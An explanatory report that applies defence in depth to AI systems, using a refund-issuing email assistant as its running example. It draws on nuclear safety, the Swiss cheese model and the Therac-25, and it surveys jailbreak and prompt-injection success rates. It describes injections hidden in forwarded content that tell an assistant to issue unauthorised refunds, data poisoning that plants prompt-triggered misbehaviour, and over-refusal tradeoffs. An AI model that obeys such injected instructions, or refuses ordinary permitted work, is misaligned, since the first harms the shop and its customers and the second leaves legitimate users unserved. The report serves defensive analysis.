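# Defence in depth for AI systems: the model, the safeguards around it and their governance

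## What defence in depth means, and what counts as a model and a system

Defence in depth means protecting against a harm with several safeguards that fail for different reasons, so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm. The idea comes from military strategy. Nuclear engineers and computer security specialists later adopted it. In artificial intelligence, it means treating a well-trained model as one safeguard among several. The others come from the software around the model, the people who monitor it and the rules of the organisation that runs it.

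Suppose an online shop has an email assistant that reads customers' messages and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a £38 lamp arrived with a cracked shade. The shop's software combines the email with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the order record, and sends all of this as text to a language model. The model returns text containing a reply to the customer and a line, in an agreed format, requesting a £38 refund on that order. No money moves until ordinary code reads that line and calls the payment provider.

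The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. By itself it cannot send an email or pay anybody. The AI system is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, filters, logs, users and operating rules. Legislation also separates the two, though it uses its own terms. This system is also an agent, because it takes actions through tools over several steps. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the deployer, here the shop, is the one that put it to use. The same model could be part of another system that only drafts replies for a clerk to check and send. It would make the same mistakes there, but a bad draft would take up a minute of the clerk's time without losing the shop any money.

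*AI Safety* (2026) divides failures in the same way. Model-level failures lie in how a model interprets and pursues a goal, and system-level failures lie in the infrastructure, the permissions, the oversight and the code that connects the model to the world. A fraudster may well need both kinds: a model that accepts a sad story as proof of damage, and payment code that accepts any order number, including another customer's.

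Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack that come up constantly. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a customer might forward a receipt without knowing that a third party has hidden a line in it telling the assistant to refund ten other orders. The distinction is less clear in an inbox, because an email is both a request and content.

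### Where a safeguard can sit

The shop and the developer can put safeguards in at least seven places:

- Training: the developer teaches the model to refuse some requests and to keep to instructions such as a refund policy.
- Input: a filter, meaning a separate classifier, checks each email before the model receives it.
- Output: another filter checks the reply and the refund request before either takes effect.
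- Permissions: the assistant's payment account can refund only existing orders, only to the original card, and only up to £50 at a time.
- Monitoring: a person or an automatic control follows refunds over days and weeks and reacts if they double.
- Human approval: a member of staff signs off anything above £50.
- Organisation: the shop settles who may change these limits, who tests the assistant before an update and who gets the phone call when something goes wrong.

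*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) gives a similar inventory for agents, sorted by purpose. Input filters, tool controls, output screening and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) are for prevention, while monitoring and human approval provide evidence. Its example of a single-layer failure is from 2023, when Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT and the company responded with a ban. The leak came through the users, who are part of the AI system, and did not require the model to malfunction. The natural safeguard would have been a check on text leaving the company.

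A safeguard in one place does not remove the need for safeguards elsewhere. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that checks at the moment of action cannot fully neutralise poisoned input, and that a system that reads its input well still needs limits on what it may do.

A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent, detect or limit a harm when another safeguard has failed. Suppose the shop writes "never refund more than £50" into the system prompt and counts this as a layer on top of the model's training. The instruction works only if the model obeys it, so a jailbreak that defeats the training probably defeats the instruction too. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts. A £50 cap in the payment code is a layer, because it holds whatever text the model produces.

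### From armies to reactors to networks

Military defence in depth was meant to delay attackers as much as to block them. EBSCO's reference entry *Defense in depth (computing)* describes layers that slow an attack and reduce its impact, which gives the defender time to detect it and respond.

The concept entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). Its fullest statement for this report's purposes is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), known as INSAG-10, by INSAG, an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Early practice had three levels: cautious design, control of operation, and engineered safety features. Experience, including the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, led engineers to plan for worse accidents, and INSAG-10 has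 five levels.

| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control accidents that the design anticipates | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and keep an accident from getting worse | Complementary measures; accident management |
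| 5 | Mitigate the effects of a large radioactive release | Off-site emergency response |

Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, and INSAG treats their independence as a key element of the scheme. The levels are distinct from the physical barriers in a water reactor, which typically has four: the fuel matrix, its cladding, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. Engineers began by adding successive barriers, but INSAG explains that this was not enough because nothing in a series of barriers protects the barriers themselves.

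Two further points in INSAG-10 apply rather well to software. The first is that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. A shop that suspends human approval during the Christmas rush because its filters are still on breaks this rule. The second is that reliability is easier to confirm when there are several independent levels, because each needs only moderate reliability and operators can estimate a moderate failure rate from experience. If everything depends on one level, the required failure rate may be so low that nobody has the data to confirm it.

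Veneau and colleagues held that the Fukushima accidents of 2011 confirmed the merits of the doctrine, though they worked for the French operator EDF and so were not neutral. In 2024, INSAG still called defence in depth a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation.

According to Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was the first to apply the military strategy to network security. The NSA's public explanation, as archived in 2008, was that an adversary who breaks one barrier should promptly meet another, and so on until the attack ends. Its undated paper *Defense in Depth* assumes that even the best security products have weaknesses that an adversary will eventually find. It therefore calls for several mechanisms between attacker and target, each presenting "unique obstacles" and including some means of detection. Against a malicious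 insider, for example, the first line of defence is physical and personnel security, and the second is access control with an audit trail. The paper also divides the work among people, technology and operations.

Some of the most useful tools are older than that paper. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Three of them bear directly on the refund assistant:

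- Least privilege: every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. The assistant needs to see the order in question, and it has no business in the payroll.
- Complete mediation: the system must check every access for authority. The payment code checks each refund, including the fifth one in a conversation whose first four were fine.
- Fail-safe defaults: access rests on explicit permission, so the default is refusal. If the code cannot match an email to an order, no refund goes out.

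Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal as the default because a mechanism that wrongly refuses access attracts complaints and gets fixed, while one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed for a long time. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that their principle of least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

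### The Swiss cheese model

The image most people now associate with defence in depth comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for medical readers in which the psychologist James Reason compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

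The Swiss cheese model draws directly on nuclear engineering. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traced it to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later suggested the comparison to cheese.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a clerk who approves a refund without reading the request. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as giving each clerk several hundred approvals a shift, and can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and fix them before an accident happens.

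Diagrams of the Swiss cheese model leave out some things that matter a lot for AI systems. They show the holes as fixed, but Reason wrote that the holes continually open, shut and shift. The holes in the assistant's defences move whenever the developer updates the AI model, the shop adds a product with unusual refund terms, or somebody posts a new jailbreak online, so a test of a filter in March is weak evidence of how well it works in June.

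The drawing also obscures the fact that a single cause can open several holes, because it suggests that they line up by coincidence. Reason's own article gives the example of Chernobyl, where the operators switched off successive safety systems. INSAG-10 gives the examples of fire, flood and earthquake, which can start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Larouzee and Le Coze quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who objected that the cheese model assumes independent barriers. They reply that the critics had looked only at the simplified picture of 2000. A version that Reason published in 1993 had a separate arrow running from management decisions straight to the defences, so it included the idea of a shared cause that the later picture left out. This matters for any estimate of how much protection layers give, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)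 points out that multiplying their miss rates is valid only if they fail independently.

The Swiss cheese model also fits attackers badly. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes it as drawing attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That emphasis suits a hospital, but a fraudster who writes to the refund assistant forty times with small variations is deliberately looking for holes that line up.

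In *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, each slice is a precaution against a particular hazard, such as surgery on the wrong side of the body. The number of layers in a system therefore means little until someone names the harm. Even if the shop's filter for abusive language is excellent, it doesn't count as a layer against false refund claims.

### Copies of a safeguard, and one very strong safeguard

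Redundancy means having more than one of the same thing. It protects well against random breakdown, because if one pump wears out, an identical one can take over. But both pumps will share any design fault. In addition to redundancy, INSAG-10 therefore calls for diversity of equipment or function to protect against shared faults in design, manufacture or maintenance, and physical separation to protect against hazards such as fire. In the shop's case, a second copy of the same filter keeps the service running if a server crashes, but an email that gets past one copy will also get past the other.

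Obstacles that look different can still be redundancy in this sense. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues this about the successive barriers around a nuclear site, which all serve to detect or delay an intruder and achieve nothing unless a response force arrives. Adding layers within one such function makes that function more reliable, but falls short of defence in depth as reactor engineers understand it. The NSA's example of layering, nested firewalls, may also be redundancy, although its paper adds that the inner firewalls may filter more finely.

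The opposite strategy is to rely on one excellent barrier. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this search for a single extremely dependable technique the "unitary model" of AI safety. It contrasts this approach with defence in depth, which OpenAI lists among its core safety principles. *From Alignment to Access Control* compares an AI model on its own to a doughnut, a single slice with a hole in the middle. Further training can shrink the hole, but the model is still only one layer of defence.

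Sometimes a system has to rely on a single barrier. INSAG-10 acknowledges that independent levels of defence may not be feasible against the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. Engineers therefore choose the materials with special care, inspect the vessel periodically and add extra safety margins. These precautions make a failure less likely, but there is little to fall back on if the vessel fails anyway.

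### Four jobs for a layer

Layers also differ in when they act. INSAG-10 separates preventing accidents from limiting their consequences, and according to the NSA's paper, defenders should protect, detect, react and recover. For an AI system, the work of the layers can be divided into four jobs.

Some layers are preventive. For example, the rule that refunds go only to the original card stops a thief from collecting money on somebody else's order, however persuasive the email. INSAG gives priority to prevention because a nuclear plant is more predictable before it leaves normal operation than after.

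Other safeguards detect failures rather than prevent them. Comparing refunds with returned goods each day will not stop the first false claim, but it can reveal the pattern by the twentieth. Saltzer and Schroeder compared mechanisms that only record a breach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving damage. They warned that a clever attacker can undo the record, so the assistant should be unable to edit its own refund log.

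A layer can also limit the damage. With a cap of £50 per refund and £500 per day, an attacker who has beaten the model and both filters can take at most £500 a day. People easily overlook this function. Perneger asked 85 people what a slice could represent in the Swiss cheese model. Most worked in healthcare quality, and all said they knew the Swiss cheese model. Of the 85, 61 chose a barrier that protects patients from harm, and only 14 chose a procedure that reduces the consequences of an error. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the gap is wide.

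The remaining job is recovery. The shop can reverse a payment that has not yet settled, limit the assistant to drafting, and write to the customers whose orders the attack affected. How much this helps depends on the harm. The shop may get a wrong refund back, but it cannot unsend an email that gave one customer's home address to another.

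## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system

All these layers cost money and staff time, and the shop could skip most of them if it could buy a model good enough to trust with refunds on its own. The case for building them anyway rests on five premises:

1. No training method makes a model's behaviour reliable enough for high-stakes use.
2. Whether an output does harm often depends on context that the model cannot see.
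3. Safeguards outside the model can prevent or limit harm when the model fails.
4. These safeguards fail for sufficiently different reasons.
5. They keep working only if someone is responsible for them.

The conclusion is that responsible use of AI depends on architecture and governance as well as on the model.

Premises 1 and 2 are separate reasons to doubt that a model can be the only safeguard. Premise 1 is about how often training fails, and it could become false if training improved enough. Premise 2 would still be true even if training were perfect, because a model that never broke a rule could still write a polite letter that a fraudster then uses.

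Neither premise gives a reason to add layers. If models are unreliable and nothing outside them helps, it is sensible to keep them out of high-stakes work. The argument therefore needs premise 3. It also needs premise 4, because if the same trick gets an email past the model and both filters, the three layers work as only one safeguard. Premise 5 brings in governance, because the £50 cap on refunds protects the shop only until somebody raises it to clear a backlog. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the harm is serious enough to justify the expense. For example, a tool that suggests headlines to a newspaper editor probably needs no safeguard beyond the editor.

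### What the model cannot see

The best-known defence of premise 2 is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They objected to the idea that developers can make a model safe in itself. They saw this idea behind much current practice, including red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They argued that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

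Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person. But a phishing email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the recipient should click on a link. Colleagues send each other such emails every day. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the person asking for the email doesn't need to show the model. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be certain of never writing a phishing email.

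Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request, word for word, and 10 of them are phishers. The model has no information that distinguishes the phishers, so it refuses both groups at the same rate, *r*. It then misses a share 1 − *r* of the phishers and wrongly refuses a share *r* of everybody else. These two error rates add up to 100% whatever *r* is, so training can change *r* but cannot reduce their sum. If *r* is 90%, the model refuses 9 phishers and 891 honest users.

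This applies only when malicious and legitimate requests look the same. A careless phisher who asks for "a phishing email that pretends to be from a bank" reveals the intent, and a model can be trained to recognise it. The developer can also give the model more context, such as the user's earlier requests. An agent that carries out a whole attack has the malicious steps in its context. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such an attack, in which an AI system gathers information from social media, writes the email, takes over the account, extracts data and hides the traces. They give it as an example of what red teams should warn about early, but it also makes premise 2 weaker for agents than for a model that writes a single email.

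An attacker can split the job among several accounts or do the incriminating step by hand. Users may also lie about their purpose. If a university vouches for its biologists so that a model will answer them more freely, the model gains some useful context, but the vouching happens outside the model.

For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

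If the scanner is itself a language model, its performance also depends on the system around it. According to its abstract, as reproduced by OpenTrain, the PhishNChips study tested 11 models as email agents, each with 10 kinds of system prompt. One model missed from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the prompt, so any miss rate quoted for it should come with a description of the setup. This differs slightly from premise 2, because the model can see its own prompt.

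### Where the argument is weaker

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning, less convincingly, to biological weapons. They argue that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are the later steps of obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions that arise along the way are about synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps a bioterrorist would require making it refuse to help with any bioengineering.

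But no single layer has to be completely reliable. A model that refuses only the most specific questions about dangerous pathogens can still slow an attacker down, and it obstructs far fewer honest people than a model that refuses to write emails. The claim that models add little to an internet search was also a judgement about the models of early 2024, so it needs rechecking with each generation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought the evidence was poor. They criticised an OpenAI study that compared models with the internet as sources of information, arguing that what mattered was whether AI could help somebody obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

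Their disinformation example is stronger. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist, who can ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

They also allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model needs no further context to refuse requests for it, and they consider it important that models do refuse. Memorised copyrighted text is another. The essay originally included non-consensual intimate imagery, until a reader pointed out that it has the same problem as the phishing email. The model has no information about whether the person pictured consented, so it can block the non-consensual images only by refusing all intimate images.

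In correcting the mistake, Narayanan and Kapoor added that many developers do refuse all nudity, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. This is a large concession, because it means a model can lack the deciding context and still be a good place for a safeguard, as long as refusing everyone does little harm. Refusing all nudity disappoints some users, but an office assistant would be ruined if it refused all emails. Premise 2 therefore doesn't settle where a safeguard should go until someone has compared the harm from a wrong refusal with the harm from a miss.

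Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with several of the essay's points and disagreed with others. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. He thought that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either option are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written that aligning and red teaming models is not useless. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "property". Whether a car journey is safe depends on the road, the weather and the driver as well as the brakes, but better brakes still make most journeys safer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the safety of an AI model's use depends on its surroundings, and O'Keefe is right that improving the model can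 be the best way to make that use safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor do differ from O'Keefe on where to look first. They start outside the model and treat the exceptions as few, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. The correction about intimate imagery supports O'Keefe's approach, because it extends the list of harms worth tackling in the model to any harm for which blanket refusal has little downside.

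The essay is also mostly about misuse. Some of this is fairly innocent, such as a student getting a model to do their homework, which the model cannot distinguish from any other writing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that their argument often applied to bias, accidents and prompt injection too, "though less strongly", but they did not develop this claim. Safety engineering supports premise 2 better for accidents that involve no misuse, such as the refund assistant paying the wrong customer by mistake.

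### Leveson and the Therac-25

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, traced the discipline of system safety to the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s (interview with her publisher, MIT Press, carried by MIT News). *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her summary of the discipline's central idea from her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

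Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that an engineer can learn how reliable a valve is by examining it, but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what the valve connects to. Similarly, a developer can measure how often a model refuses a set of harmful requests. The result is useful information about the model under those test conditions, but the shop can't tell from it whether its refund system is safe.

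Accidents can happen even when every component works. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software interpreted them as a landing and shut down the engines. The craft crashed even though the legs and the software both behaved as specified.

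The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses.

The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The software was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and because of a programming error it missed changes made after that period began. Her correction appeared on the screen and reached the part of the program that positioned the turntable, but not the part that set the beam.

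The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the overdose. Three weeks after the first accident, the same sequence gave another patient a fatal overdose.

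The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same software error. Leveson and Turner report that at a University of Chicago centre that used one for teaching, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times in a week. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the students' unconventional ways of editing the settings. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these hardware safeguards in the Therac-25, which relied more on software.

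The same fault blew fuses in one machine and killed people in another. In her retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) concluded that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe.

The hardware on the Therac-20 also hid the fault. Nobody had looked for it because it had caused no harm, and AECL reused software whose clean record was partly due to the circuits around it. A company runs the same risk when it moves a model from a product with good filters to one without them. AECL's 1983 safety analysis made matters worse by leaving out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for the number.

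The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, illustrates premise 3. Fixing individual bugs did not make it safe because, as Leveson and Turner put it, "there will always be another bug". The eventual correction plan from its manufacturer, AECL, included a circuit that would shut down the beam independently of the software.

The comparison with AI has limits. AECL built both the software and the machine, so it could decide where to put each safeguard. The developer of a general-purpose model often has no control over the systems that other companies build on it, and training may be the only safeguard that stays with the model in all of them, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work on the model's safety, even if every deployer should consider the safety of the system.

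Leveson's work also does not support adding layers for their own sake. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways of making something safe, and would rather remove the hazard. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Leveson's 1995 column *Safety as a System Property* similarly warns that complexity added to software for safety may cause more accidents than it prevents. The shop might do better to limit its assistant to drafting refunds than to put a third filter on an assistant that pays them.

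### Useless, insufficient, or in the wrong place

People on both sides of this debate often conflate three claims: that training a model for safety is useless, that it is insufficient, and that most defences belong outside the model.

The participants in this debate agree that training is insufficient for safety. Leveson holds the equivalent view about software, O'Keefe accepts that some interventions belong outside the model, and the argument from the five premises requires only that training is insufficient. Hardly anyone claims that training is useless. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny it, although their title is easy to misread as saying so.

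People disagree about whether most defences belong outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most defences against misuse do. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay in favour of open-source AI, leans the same way, since it recommends regulating high-risk applications and making the people most responsible for harm directly liable. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) comes close to this view when it argues that detection is more important than prevention. But it also argues that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", which depends at least partly on how the model is trained.

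O'Keefe rejects any general rule of this kind. Leveson doesn't hold one either, despite what her slogan suggests. Her 1995 column allows for protection in the system, the component or both, and in 2017 she wrote that engineers should build protection against software errors into both.

The accuracy of the three claims depends on the harm. The claim that training is useless is nearly true for a carefully worded phishing request, because the request contains almost no sign of malicious intent. Training still stops careless phishers, but most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

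Child abuse imagery is almost the reverse case. No further context could make the image acceptable, so a correct refusal does not harm legitimate users, and the model is an obvious place for the first safeguard. Training is still insufficient, but the reason is premise 1 (a jailbreak may get past it) rather than premise 2. A separate output filter is therefore worth having, even if it has no more information about the user than the model does.

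### A tool that ranks CVs

Both of those examples involve somebody with bad intentions. Premise 2 also applies where nobody has any.

Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications from 0 to 100, and the model unjustifiably takes five points off every applicant with a career gap of more than a year. How much harm this does depends on the company's cut-off score, which is not an input to the model. If the company's software automatically rejects everyone below 70, and 40 of the applicants with gaps deserve scores between 70 and 74, all 40 lose their chance of an interview because of the flaw. If the cut-off is 40 instead, and only three applicants with gaps deserve scores between 40 and 44, three people are rejected because of the same flaw.

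Human review also changes the outcome. A recruiter who reads every application and uses the scores only to set the reading order may correct the error, but may be more tired by the time they reach the lowest-ranked applicants. A company that keeps the cut-off at 70 could have someone read every application that scored between 60 and 69, so that a person would see all 40. An appeal can catch mistakes that reviewers miss if rejected applicants know they can appeal and the person hearing the appeal has the authority to reverse the decision.

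Training can clearly help here, because the five-point penalty is a measurable fault in the model. A developer who removes it helps applicants at every company that uses the tool, whatever cut-off each company chooses. The developer can find much of the problem without knowing the context, which may be why Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument was weaker for bias than for misuse.

But removing the penalty would not make the hiring process fair. A model with no average bias against any group will still misjudge some individuals, and those people have no remedy if the company applies a strict cut-off and allows no appeal. The company might also add a rule that rejects anyone without five years of continuous employment, which would bring back the disadvantage the developer had removed.

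None of the shop's defences against fraudsters would help, because there is no malicious input to filter and no stolen money to recover. The layers that matter for fairness are the choice of cut-off, the human review and the appeal, and they must be able to fail independently of the model, as the Therac-20's circuits could. If the company handles an appeal by running the CV through the same model again, the applicant loses the same five points.

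## What training a model can and cannot guarantee

The developer of the CV tool can find the five-point penalty because it affects every applicant with a career gap. Premise 1, that no training method makes a model's behaviour reliable enough for high-stakes use, is about faults that are much harder to find. A model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply when somebody words it a little differently.

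### How training produces a refusal

A language model begins as a network that predicts how a text continues. It gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, the software picks one, and the process repeats. At this stage the model may well answer a request for a scam letter with a scam letter. Developers then train it further, usually with several methods at once.

The best-established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the network to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to a scam letter, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests for scam letters. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that human ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and the model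 learns from the flaws too.

Developers also write down principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model to apply them. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model of September 2026, the company trains the model on many varied examples of how the principles apply in practice. The stated aim is "judgment that generalizes to new situations".

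In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained another model to invent attacks, because people are slow at it.

A model's resistance to injected instructions depends on a ranking of sources called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules and the system prompt outrank the user, and text that the model merely reads while working has no authority. Training presents the model with conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. In the shop's case, the model should follow the system prompt over a customer who demands a £500 refund, and should treat a line hidden in a forwarded receipt only as part of the receipt.

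Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising for complex harms such as help with weapons, but less so for simple ones such as offensive text. Developers can't be sure they have found every dangerous document in a huge dataset. Removing knowledge also makes the model less useful, because a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities, for example, can't help to fix them.

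### Why the result is a tendency

Apart from removing data, all of these methods change probabilities. Training raises the model's average score over a sample of situations. If the model mishandles 100 examples in a sample of a million, fixing them would raise the average by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, so training does little to correct them. Situations outside the sample don't affect the score, and the model's behaviour in them depends on how well it generalises.

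The payment code, by contrast, compares each payment with the £50 cap and blocks any that exceed it, including payments prompted by emails that no programmer imagined.

Training a model to resist injected instructions is particularly difficult because the system prompt, the email and the order record all reach it as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are part of the same stream, and the model gives them weight only because it was trained to. Language models have no equivalent of the separation in a well-built database application, which sends commands and customers' details separately so that text entered as a surname cannot run as a command. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed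 it in 2025.

Later training can also undo earlier training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a technique for removing harmful knowledge from a model. In other experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. A deployer who adapts a model to its own products may therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to.

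### How often attacks succeed

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. The figure comes from prompt-injection results that developers themselves reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers' success rates had been falling, but only slightly.

Much of the newer evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests in attacking them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one of these contests, on prompt injection. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. In the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

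Gray Swan also turns contest attacks into benchmarks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

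OpenAI reported a similar test of GPT-6 Astra using 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, with safeguards on. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the results that Schneier reproduced, Sol's figure was 20.0%. Two reports may therefore not be comparable even if they use the same named benchmark and number of attempts, so it is safest to compare models within the same test.

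Failure rates under attack still vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported Gray Swan's results as of December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time.

OpenAI's own tests show lower rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) put Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% when GPT-Red attacked through the chat and 3.77% when the instructions were in outside content. For Astra, OpenAI reported about 0.01% and 0.21%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, so these figures may be a weaker guide to attackers who use other methods.

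OpenAI said that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. Developers choose such prompts because they are hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives newer results from outside the company for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke the model's safeguards 1.4% of the time, and the rate for biological weapons was 2.9%. These rates may reflect filters as well as training.

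Gray Swan's contest that month shows how much effort attackers will put in. Over 12 days, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded, so a skilled minority poses much of the danger.

A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced an index that measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessors on both.

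### The same model in different settings

Test results from one setting can be a very poor guide to how a model behaves in another. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) reports 950 tests on agents built from five models. One DeepSeek model never followed instructions injected through an agent's memory but always followed those injected through a tool's output.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in February 2026, show a similar gap. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

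The added safeguards varied just as much in how far they helped:

| Test | Failure rate without the added safeguard | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, injection through a graphical interface, within 200 attempts (Anthropic) | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, injection through web pages, per attempt (Anthropic) | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unintended outcomes in office tasks (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 8.0% |
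| GPT-6 Astra, unintended outcomes in office tasks (OpenAI) | 3.4% | 3.0% |

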